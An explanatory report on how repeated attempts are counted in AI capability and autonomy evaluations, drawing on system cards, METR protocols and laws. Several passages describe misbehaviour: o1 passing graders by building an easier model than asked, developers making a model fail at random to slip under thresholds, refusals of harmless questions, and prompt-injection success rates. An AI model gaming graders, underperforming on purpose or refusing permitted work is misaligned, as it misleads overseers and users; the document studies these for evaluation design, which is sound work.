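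Choosing among several attempts can change a score substantially. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced a Pro version of the model for some paid plans, and OpenAI also offers developers a "pro mode". The announcement reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. A product that made four attempts and chose among them better than chance would score somewhere between the two figures for each model. This could not have changed Astra's cybersecurity tier, because OpenAI had already placed the model in the highest one, but it could change the tier of a model that scored a few points below the threshold for a higher tier.

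Users can also repeatedly run a product that makes several parallel attempts at each answer. An evaluator measuring what these users can do should count each answer as one attempt, however many attempts went into it.

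## Single-attempt success and consistent success as criteria

A deployer who gives an agent a task once and uses whatever it returns needs to know the agent's single-attempt success rate. She doesn't need a verifier because she has no other attempts to choose from. If she gives the agent the same job every night and nobody checks the results, she may care more about consistent success. The two measures can differ widely for an agent that is usually right, and an autonomy line has to use one or the other.

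### Why METR averaged repeated runs

In its 2024 example protocol, METR scored each task by the agent's average success over all its runs. METR conceded that going from 0% to 10% on a task should count for more than going from 70% to 80%, but it kept the average, mainly because most of its tasks were routine ones that a dangerous agent would have to do in long sequences.

The way probabilities multiply across steps supports this choice. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of 20 steps has only a 12% chance of completing them all (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The chance is 0.08% at 70% per step, 1.2% at 80% and 82% at 99%. Going from 0% to 10% per step leaves it at practically zero. METR therefore conceded too much for tasks where every step must succeed, because the last improvements matter most there. Its concession is right for tasks where one success is enough, and for those it proposed giving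 the agent ten times the budget to divide as it likes.

With that budget, an agent might do better than its pass@10, because within one long attempt it can learn from its earlier efforts. In 2024 METR generally didn't see agents make good use of much larger budgets, but agents have improved so much since then that this may no longer be true.

METR also objected that a threshold based on "does the model do this at least once" is very noisy. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success at a task and each test consists of ten attempts. The agent will succeed at least once in 40% of tests, and two runs of the test will disagree 48% of the time. METR pointed out that such a test is more likely to misclassify a model, and that people will trust it less if the same model gets a lower classification on a rerun. A developer could also repeat the test until it gets the result it wants. In this example,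 three runs give a 94% chance of at least one test with no successes. If the rule instead required an average success rate of at least 50% over the ten attempts, the agent would meet it in about one test in 16,000.

Averages are also noisy when an agent is close to the threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 50% succeeds at least five times in ten attempts only 62% of the time. Pass@k becomes much steadier when an evaluator averages it over a few hundred tasks, so METR's objection applies more to rules that a single success can trigger than to pass@k itself. METR's protocol has a separate rule for reruns. If the 95% confidence interval for the score includes the threshold, the evaluator must either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above it.

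### Mistakes that agents repair

An agent that goes wrong on 10% of steps has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps if a single mistake ends the sequence, but agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If the agent repairs four out of five, only 2% of steps end in a lasting failure, and its chance of completing all 20 rises to 67%. If it repairs half, the chance is 36%.

The single-attempt success rate already includes some of this repair. An agent that breaks a server's configuration, reads the error message and fixes the file has succeeded at the task. When the 20 steps are whole tasks, the 90% success rate therefore includes the repairs the agent made within each task. The objection then applies only to mistakes the agent discovers in a later task, such as renting a server that turns out to have too little memory when the agent tries to run a model on it.

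*One Success Isn't Reliability* sorted the failed attempts of 14 models on its 507 business tasks by their most visible sign of failure. On average, 79.9% of failures fell into a group in which the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. The share was 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5, perhaps because strong models make few mistakes of other kinds. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how many errors the agents repaired in successful attempts. But they suggest that the compounding of step failures still matters despite repair, even for leading models.

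### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

An evaluator can avoid guessing the repair rate by testing long tasks whole, as METR does when it measures time horizons. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task has to be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem counts as a long task, and an agent's result on it reflects both its mistakes and its repairs.

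METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length, measured by how long the task takes a person. The agent itself is usually several times faster. The usual 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. The older tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

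The gap between the two horizons depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Its odds are even at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. If a regulator sets a threshold at eight-hour tasks, the agent exceeds it by its 50% horizon but not by its 80% horizon.

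METR reports that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so choosing 80% mostly delays when models cross a threshold. The delay in this example is two doublings, or about eight months if horizons double every four months. That is a long time for a rule meant to take effect before a model becomes dangerous. But 80% is the more useful level for a company deciding whether to hand over eight-hour jobs without checking the work, and it may still be too low.

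A stricter level quickly becomes impractical to measure. On the same curve, the agent's 99% horizon is just under 10 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could change the result a great deal. For example, if 2% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

An 80% success rate at a given task length is also an average over tasks. As with agents A and B, it could come from an agent that always completes the same four out of five tasks and always fails the fifth, with a pass^10 of 80%, or from one that has an 80% chance of completing each task on any attempt, with a pass^10 of 10.7%.

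METR's measurements of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, fall between these two patterns. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With six runs per task, that corresponds to a pass@6 of about 67% and a pass^6 of about 33%, with an average success rate near 50%. GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks it always completed if it were run more times, since an agent with a 90% chance of completing a task has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs.

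### What tests of consistent success have found

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for customer service agents, and other researchers have since applied it to a wider range of work. The business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* come from retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records in a database. Software then checks the final records, and the attempt fails if the agent made a wrong change, missed a change or changed something it should have left alone.

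Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. It would therefore have exceeded a 50% threshold on single-attempt success but not on pass^20. Kimi K3 had a much larger gap between the two measures, with 57.4% on single attempts and a pass^20 of 17.6%.

The models also ranked differently on single-attempt success and pass^20. Among the models that the researchers had not trained further, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single-attempt success, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20. The older GPT-5.4 had a single-attempt rate of 65.4%. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that if GPT-6 Astra succeeds once at a task, it succeeds again on a second attempt about 94% of the time, compared with about 85% for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra can do fewer of these tasks, but it does them more dependably. A regulator drawing an autonomy line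 would therefore rank the two models differently depending on which of these properties it had in mind.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks that go beyond fixing bugs: answering questions about a program, writing tests for it, and reorganising its code without changing what it does. Each agent made three attempts per task. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had a single-attempt success rate of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%, meaning that it solved 29.2% of tasks on all three attempts. The remaining successes must come from tasks it solved once or twice, so its pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once, must lie between 51% and 72%.

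Changing the scaffold affected single-attempt success much more than consistent success. In a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, GPT-5.4's single-attempt rate was 38.0%, 5.5 points lower than in Codex, but its pass^3 was 28.9%, almost the same as in Codex. With Codex, the model seems to have succeeded more often without solving many more tasks consistently. The single-attempt rates have intervals of about ±3.3 points, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

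The most recent of these tests, Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses much easier material. It has 544 questions that most people can answer quickly, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The models had no tools and gave a single reply per attempt, so the scores describe the model alone rather than an agent.

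| Test and model | k | Pass@k | Pass@1 | Pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 89.4% | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 51–72% | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 85.4% | 74.8% | 60.9% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of criterion hardly matters for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, because it answers nearly all of these questions correctly every time and almost never gets the rest right.

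The headline figure is lower because Kelly and colleagues mainly report a stricter score, which credits a model for a group only if it answers each of the four variants correctly four times, giving sixteen correct answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% on this measure. Requiring four correct answers to the same question lowers its score by only 0.3 points, from 97.8% to 97.5%, and requiring this for all four variants lowers it by another 5.1 points. If its failures on the four variants were unrelated, it would score 90.4%. Inconsistency accounts for a larger share of the weaker models' shortfall. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score comes from questions that a model gets wrong every time, and half from questions it gets right only some of the time.

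Small differences between models also look large on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers have to be right. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a set of earlier models had got wrong at least once, so these failures are more common than they would be on ordinary simple questions. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

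### Where consistent success fits

Pass^k suits unsupervised work that nobody can redo. Suppose a company lets an agent send payments overnight and cannot recover a payment sent to the wrong account. If staff check the records only once every 20 nights, the company wants to know the chance of 20 correct nights in a row. That chance is 82% for an agent that succeeds on 99% of nights and 36% for one that succeeds on 95%, a much larger gap than the one between their single-attempt rates.

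Even here, pass^k is the right measure only if one failure is about as bad as several. When losses add up, the expected number of failures, k(1 − p), is a better guide, and it requires only the single-attempt success rate p. For example, an agent that issues 1,000 small refunds and gets each one right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes, so pass^k makes it look unusable. But it makes one mistake on average, which most shops would accept.

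The bigger problem with requiring consistent success is that an autonomy line serves a different purpose from a company's decision to rely on an agent. The company wants to avoid trusting an unreliable agent, so a criterion that is hard to meet protects it. A regulator wants to avoid overlooking an agent that could do harm. If meeting the criterion triggers stricter rules, making it harder to meet is more lenient, because fewer agents become subject to those rules. An agent that produces a working cyberattack on 60% of its attempts has a pass^10 of 0.6%. It would fall far below almost any line based on consistent success, although an attacker using it would succeed on the first try more often than not.

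Pass^k is no better a guide to whether an agent can complete a dangerous project that requires a long sequence of successes, because it measures repeated success at one task and the steps of such a project are different tasks. Testing the agent on the whole project, and letting it repair its mistakes, would give better evidence than any calculation from its results on the individual steps.

### The choice of k

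Pass^k falls as k grows, so if a regulator requires a pass^k of 50% on a task, the single-attempt success rate needed to meet that requirement rises with k.

| k | Single-attempt success needed for a pass^k of 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 79.4% |
| 8 | 91.7% |
| 20 | 96.6% |

A deployer can base k on the facts of the job, such as the number of nights between checks. A regulator who doesn't know how people will use a model has no similar basis for choosing k. Single-attempt success has a practical advantage because it doesn't require choosing k, so nobody can pick a value to suit the result.

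People would also do badly on consistent success if k were large. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each group to four people, who worked without calculators or other aids. On the questions kept in the benchmark, 90.8% of individual answers were right. Someone with that accuracy on every question, and whose errors were independent, would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody would conclude that this person can't answer simple questions without help. With a large enough k, a consistent-success threshold tests whether someone avoids occasional mistakes, but people who make such mistakes do most of the world's unsupervised work.

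A criterion based on Cover@τ, the share of tasks solved with probability at least τ, avoids part of this difficulty because more attempts make the estimate more precise without making the criterion stricter.

### Faulty tasks and deliberate failures

An impossible task lowers pass@1, pass@k and pass^k by the same amount, because every attempt at it fails. Intermittent faults, such as a test that randomly fails a correct program or a simulated customer who sometimes leaves out a necessary detail, affect the three measures differently. Pass@k hides these faults because only one of the k attempts has to succeed, while pass^k exaggerates them because all k must succeed.

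Grading by a model can introduce such faults. In *SWE Atlas*, an answer to a question about a program must satisfy every item on a checklist averaging 10.5 items, and a language model judges each item. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied items at random, a perfect agent would have a pass@3 of 99.9%, a pass@1 of about 90% and a pass^3 of about 73%. The actual judge is probably more consistent than that. When Raghavendra and colleagues had it grade the same answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of items. This check would not reveal errors that the judge repeats every time, but those errors would lower pass^3 no more than pass@1.

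Checking tasks carefully takes a lot of work. After removing the questions that too many people got wrong, Kelly and colleagues still had 251 groups, and they discarded 115 of them because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, problems with the automatic grading or variants that didn't match the original. These were short questions with short answers. Tasks that take an agent hours can have faults in far more places. If an agent fails one attempt in 20 at such a task, the cause may be a mistake by the agent or a fault in the task.

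A consistent-success line also rewards a developer for occasional failures. Suppose a model succeeds on every attempt at every task in a test, and its developer wants to avoid the stricter rules. If the developer makes the model fail at random 5% of the time, its single-attempt success falls only to 95%, which few customers would notice, but its pass^20 falls to 36%. To get below a 50% line on single-attempt success, the developer would have to make more than half of the attempts fail, which would be much harder to hide and would ruin the product.

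Ordinary product settings can have a similar effect to deliberate failures. On *Humanity's First Exam*, switching GPT-6.2 Astra from very high to low reasoning effort left its pass@4 at 97.9% but lowered its pass@1 from 97.8% to 94.9%. Its pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 90.7%, and its score for getting all sixteen answers in a group right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80% on that last score, the developer could have moved the model below it by submitting the low-effort setting.

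Refusals raise the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, although the questions were harmless. These refusals lowered its single-attempt success by at most 1.6 points, but they lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because a model shouldn't refuse basic questions, which makes sense when measuring how far users can depend on it. In a test for dangerous autonomy, however, a refusal is not evidence that the model can't do the task, because someone who steals the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

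Evaluators can limit these effects by choosing the settings themselves, counting refusals separately and looking at why attempts failed. Under METR's 2024 protocol, a person should read the record of every run that fell short of the maximum score, to make sure the task, the scoring or the scaffold wasn't at fault. This check matters more for a consistent-success score than for an average, because one wrongly scored run can change the result for the whole task. It also takes a lot of reading. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its attempts at 200 tasks, with 20 attempts per task, will leave about 200 failed records, some of them many hours long.

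## How developers and evaluators score repeated attempts

Developers seldom publish a general rule for counting attempts. They choose a measure for each test and usually don't explain why. OpenAI is the clearest exception. It based its choice on whether anyone could tell which attempt had worked.

### Two coding tests with opposite rules

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) reports o1's pass@128 on 18 coding problems from the company's own job interviews. These problems come with unit tests, so OpenAI reasoned that software could check every response and "only submit those that pass the unit tests". For SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues, OpenAI withheld the tests and made pass@1 its main measure, noting that a real engineer also has to write a change "without knowing the correct tests ahead of time".

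OpenAI's scoring method slightly inflated the pass@1 figure, because it gave the model five tries at each issue and averaged only the tries that produced a non-empty patch. A model that returned three empty patches, one wrong patch and one right patch would score 50% on that issue instead of 20%. This method is defensible, because any deployer can see that a patch is empty and run the agent again. But it means that o1's score of 40.9% is the success rate of an agent with a very simple verifier, and the rate for a single attempt may be lower.

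OpenAI gave no such reasons for the other tests in the card. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, it reported both pass@1 and pass@10. The earlier model o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when it had ten attempts. Pass@10 counts a competition as a success if any of the ten attempts earns a medal, but entrants in such competitions choose what to enter before they see the final ranking, so they couldn't reliably pick the best attempt. A table of laboratory-related computer tasks has columns headed "pass@10" with entries such as 17% and 83%, which OpenAI's text describes as success rates over ten attempts. That is a different measure, because pass@10 for one task attempted ten times can only be 100% if any attempt succeeds or 0% if none does.

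The card also reports that o1 and its relatives occasionally passed the automatic grader on some of OpenAI's main autonomy tasks, but staff read every passing record and found major parts of the work missing. In several runs, for example, the model had set up an easier AI model than the one the task named. OpenAI therefore did not count these tasks as passed. Pass@k makes such errors much worse because a single false pass counts as success on the task. If a grader wrongly accepts 3% of failed attempts, an agent that never succeeds will have an apparent pass@10 of 26%.

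### Twelve attempts at a security exercise

OpenAI allowed more attempts on capture-the-flag exercises, where finding the hidden string proves success. With 12 attempts at each, o1 completed 46% of the high-school exercises, 13% of the university exercises and 13% of the professional ones. OpenAI judged that this did not reach its threshold for medium risk.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) stated the rule more explicitly. The company ran each exercise 16 times, calculated pass@12 and compared the result with the thresholds of its Preparedness Framework. The o3 model scored 89%, 68% and 59% at the three levels. OpenAI concluded that neither model had reached the High threshold, partly because they had not done well enough on the professional exercises, so pass@k scores contributed to that decision.

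A pass@12 of 59% is compatible with a wide range of single-attempt success rates (pass@1). If o3 always solved 59% of the professional exercises and never solved the rest, its pass@1 would also be 59%. If all the exercises were equally hard for it, its pass@1 would be only about 7%. Because pass@12 is the more generous measure, a score below the threshold is good evidence that pass@1 would also fall below it. If o3 had scored above the threshold, a reader would also have needed its pass@1 to know whether it could do the exercises dependably.

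OpenAI also wrote that it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which is ambiguous. If this means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, the measure is equivalent to pass@16, because any success would be among the best 12. An exercise that the model solved once in 16 attempts would then score 100%, whereas the unbiased estimator of pass@12 would give it 75%.

A second test used simulated computer networks. OpenAI scored it by pass@12 when the model worked unaided or with hints, and by pass@1 when the model received part of the solution as code. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Perhaps it thought a model given that code should succeed on the first attempt. No model solved the larger network unaided in 30 trials. That result does not rule out a high pass@12, because a model with a 9.5% chance of success on each attempt would have a pass@12 of 70% and still fail 30 times in a row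 about 5% of the time.

OpenAI gave no reason in either card for choosing 12 attempts. The flag makes success recognisable, but an intruder whose first failure alerts the defenders may not get 11 more tries.

### Scoring in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, contains at least six ways of handling attempts.

| Test | How attempts count | Reason given |
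|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Progress pooled over five attempts | It is the benchmark's intended scoring |
| SRE-Bench | Pass@1 and pass@4 | None |
| ExploitGym | Success rate at each level of computing use | None |
| CyScenarioBench, run by the security company Irregular | Solved at least once, and average success rate | None |
| Resistance to adaptive attackers | The model must hold out in all n attacks | It measures the worst case |
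| Research debugging | One score, with no number of attempts | None |

ExploitBench is even more generous than pass@5. It sets 16 milestones for each of 41 known software flaws, and full success in any of the five attempts earns full credit. Otherwise, the score is the number of different milestones the model reached across all five. For example, if one attempt reaches milestones 1 to 6 and another reaches 1 to 4, 7 and 8, the score is 8 out of 16, although neither attempt reached more than six milestones. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated because the model had probably seen information about old flaws in training.

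When OpenAI reported pass@4 on SRE-Bench, it added up the computing used in all four attempts. This is good practice because a deployer pays for failed attempts too. ExploitGym plots success against the amount of text the model generates, which avoids having to choose a number of attempts. It counts a success only if the model retrieves a secret string and a second AI model confirms that it used the intended flaw. This is stricter than an attacker would be, since an attacker would be satisfied with getting in through any flaw.

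Irregular's results show most clearly how much the choice of score matters. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. If a regulator drew an autonomy line at 50%, Astra would be above it on both measures, but Sol would be above it only if one success per scenario were enough. On the scenarios each model solved at least once, Astra succeeded about 66% of the time and Sol about 45%, so Astra solved more scenarios and was also more consistent on those it solved. Irregular also estimated that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, including the cost of failed attempts.

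OpenAI's experts also had Astra look for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, with up to 64 copies of the model working on each target. OpenAI described the successes and the hours they took but gave no success rate. One confirmed success is strong evidence for a threshold about what a model *can* do, though it isn't enough to estimate how often an attacker would succeed. The experts could not offer ideas, but they checked the results. They found that the first success in the browser test was against a version lacking some protections, and asked Astra to adapt its work to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This was fairly little help, because an agent with access to the official release could have found the problem by testing its work there.

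After this mix of tests, OpenAI judged that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The card gives no formula for combining the scores. Astra had succeeded against real targets, so the decision probably did not depend on whether one benchmark used pass@1 or pass@4.

### Attacks and defences

OpenAI reverses the pass@k rule when it tests whether Astra resists attempts to make it give harmful help. If an attacker has a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. This measures the defender's consistent success, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@n. The choice makes sense because an attacker needs only one success and can usually tell when an attempt has worked.

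OpenAI scores indirect prompt injections differently. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. OpenAI reported the defence's average success rate, which rose from 96.23% for the older model to 99.79% for Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in 100 attempts would be 98% against the older model and 19% against Astra. With 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would be 88%, so an attacker who can plant a thousand web pages would probably succeed at least once.

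### The test closest to an autonomy line

The attempt count matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached the High threshold. In one test, a model must find the causes of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI described as below its indicative threshold. When discussing the result, OpenAI did not give the threshold or the number of attempts.

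Astra's score of 78.05% equals 32 out of 41 bugs. That fits either one attempt per bug or a rule that counts a bug as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. An average over several attempts could also come to 78.05%, but most averages would not match a whole number of bugs. If Astra had one attempt per bug, more attempts might have raised its score. Suppose it had a 20% chance of solving each of the nine bugs it missed. Four more attempts at each would solve about five of them and raise the score to about 91%.

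Whether OpenAI should count those extra successes depends on how easily a researcher can check the model's answer for each bug. A researcher can often test a proposed fix by running the experiment again, although this may use a lot of computing power. But the test also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover faulty training environments or misbehaviour by AI models, without being told what to look for. A researcher with five different reports on such a task may have no quick way to tell which one is right.

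In the same card, OpenAI explains how it scored refusals and why. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical biology, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to get a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, the score rose to 90%. If OpenAI also reported the debugging result under two counting rules for repeated attempts, and stated the number of attempts, readers could see whether the result depended on the rule.

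MLE-Bench Revised, another test in this group, differs from the pass@10 approach of 2024. Each agent can submit up to three solutions, see their scores on the hidden test data, and improve them, so it has limited use of the evaluator's grader during its attempt. This may suit a company's research on a well-defined metric, but it will overstate success on projects without a trusted score.

The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement within three months. According to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is OpenAI's first externally deployed model to do so, while GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess that threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers identify the tests whose counting rules matter most.

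### Publishing the count

An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing how many attempts a model made and how many succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, and the model completed the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, according to EconoTimes (2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber*).

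All the criteria agree for these two models, but 12 runs leave some uncertainty. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the model succeeds dependably on this network, but not that it succeeds almost every time. Sol's true success rate could likewise be as high as about 22%.

GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to classify. It completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if the interrupted run is dropped and 92% if it counts as a failure. If the rule required 12 successes out of 12, the model would fail because of the infrastructure problem. Because the count is public, readers can decide for themselves how to treat the interrupted run.

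### Differences between developers

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies score repeated attempts differently. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of AI companies' safety practices included tests scored by pass@1, pass@5, pass@12 and the consensus of 32 answers. For a task on which a model succeeds 30% of the time, the first three measures give 30%, 83% and 99%. The consensus, like any majority vote, also depends on whether the model's wrong answers are the same.

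Anthropic has used an average for a software test close to an autonomy threshold. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) compares the model's average over repeated runs on a set of hard software issues with a threshold of half the problems. METR also used an average for routine tasks, as did OpenAI for software issues in 2024.

### Counting an expert's help

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *expert best-of-N*, a way to measure agents that almost never succeed alone. At each step of a task, the agent proposes N actions and a human expert picks the most promising one. The evaluator measures how much information the expert's choices supplied and uses it to estimate the agent's chance of succeeding unaided.

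A choice among N options supplies at most log₂ N bits. An expert who chooses among ten options at each of five steps therefore supplies at most about 16.6 bits, and random choices would match all of hers with a probability of 1 in 100,000. In principle, counting these bits solves the problem of the engineer with ten bridge designs, because the score subtracts the expert's contribution instead of crediting it to the agent. It also distinguishes an agent that needs a little guidance from one that needs constant help, even if both would score zero on pass@10.

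But the agent could succeed without matching the expert's choices. If half of the ten options at each step would have worked, an agent choosing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of completing the task, about 3,000 times the estimate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that it underestimated the true success rate on every task they tried. They attributed this to how the method converts the expert's choices into a probability. In a safety test, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it makes a model look less autonomous than it is.

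Software can also choose among options. When METR tested o1, it adapted its scaffold in several ways, including selection among six options at each step. OpenAI reported that o1 then performed about as well as people limited to two hours per attempt, whereas with a simple scaffold it had seemed to do worse than an existing public model. Because the selection happened within each attempt, the improvement counts towards single-attempt success.

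### What laws and codes require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, doesn't specify how to score repeated attempts. The nearest requirement is that signatories "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", which means failing to bring out a model's full ability in a test. They can do this by, for example, adjusting the computing power the model can use. Their tests also have to match the resources of realistic misusers and the conditions in which people are expected to use the model.

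Those last two requirements could lead an evaluator to use pass@k for a misuser who can check hundreds of attempts, but pass@1 for an office worker who asks an agent for one report. The Code doesn't require evaluators to explain this choice in terms of what a user could verify.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers even more discretion. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act doesn't specify a success rate or number of attempts, so a developer could comply while using pass@12 for one test and pass@1 for the next.

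The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the procedure. Those records would have had to include k, because nobody can replicate a pass@k result without knowing it. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

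## A worked calculation of one model under four criteria

METR's 2024 example protocol turns an agent's success rates into a single length of time, which a developer can compare with an autonomy threshold. METR illustrates the method with made-up success rates for an imaginary agent. That agent's result ranges from 10 minutes to 10.5 hours, depending on which of four criteria is used.

### METR's scoring rule

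METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, and each level's tasks take about four times as long as those in the level below. Level 0 contains questions that take one to four minutes. Level 3 contains jobs of one to four hours, such as making a phishing site with a plausible domain and login page. At level 6, where tasks take up to 256 hours, the agent has to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet.

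The evaluator averages the runs of each task, then averages the tasks within each level, and adds up the seven results to get L. The score in hours is:

- H = 4^L / 60

An agent that completes every task at levels 0, 1 and 2 and none above them has an L of 3, so its score is 4³ = 64 minutes, the upper end of level 2. Most agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. For them, H is the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones.

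METR's first example agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at levels 0 to 4, and on none at levels 5 and 6. These rates add up to 3.34, which gives a score of 102.5 minutes, or 1.7 hours. This is a single-attempt score because METR averages runs, and it is the only one of the four scores that METR calculated. The other columns below show scores for the other three criteria, calculated from the same success rates on the assumption that all tasks at a level are equally hard for the agent and that its attempts are independent.

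For best-of-10, the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). The software submits the first attempt the verifier accepts, or nothing if the verifier rejects all ten.

| Level | Time for a person | Single attempt | Pass@10 | Pass^10 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.986 |
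| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.107 | 0.947 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.100 | 0.651 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **L** | | **3.34** | **4.65** | **1.65** | **4.07** |
| **H** | | **1.7 hours** | **10.5 hours** | **10 minutes** | **4.7 hours** |

The level 4 row matches the earlier examples of an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the other rows use the same formulas.

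Levels 3 and 4 account for 80% of the difference in L between pass@10 and a single attempt. The agent already succeeds on nearly all the short tasks, so retries add little there, and retries can't help with tasks it never completes.

### Three possible lines

A regulator might consider autonomy thresholds at 1, 4 and 8 hours. The agent exceeds the 1-hour threshold under every criterion except pass^10. It exceeds the 4-hour threshold only under pass@10 and best-of-10, and the 8-hour threshold only under pass@10.

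The 1-hour figure comes from METR, which called it very conservative. METR thought that if a model scored below 1 hour, holding its weights, deploying it or scaling it up by as much as four times was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR did not claim that models above 1 hour were dangerous. The other two lines are only illustrations.

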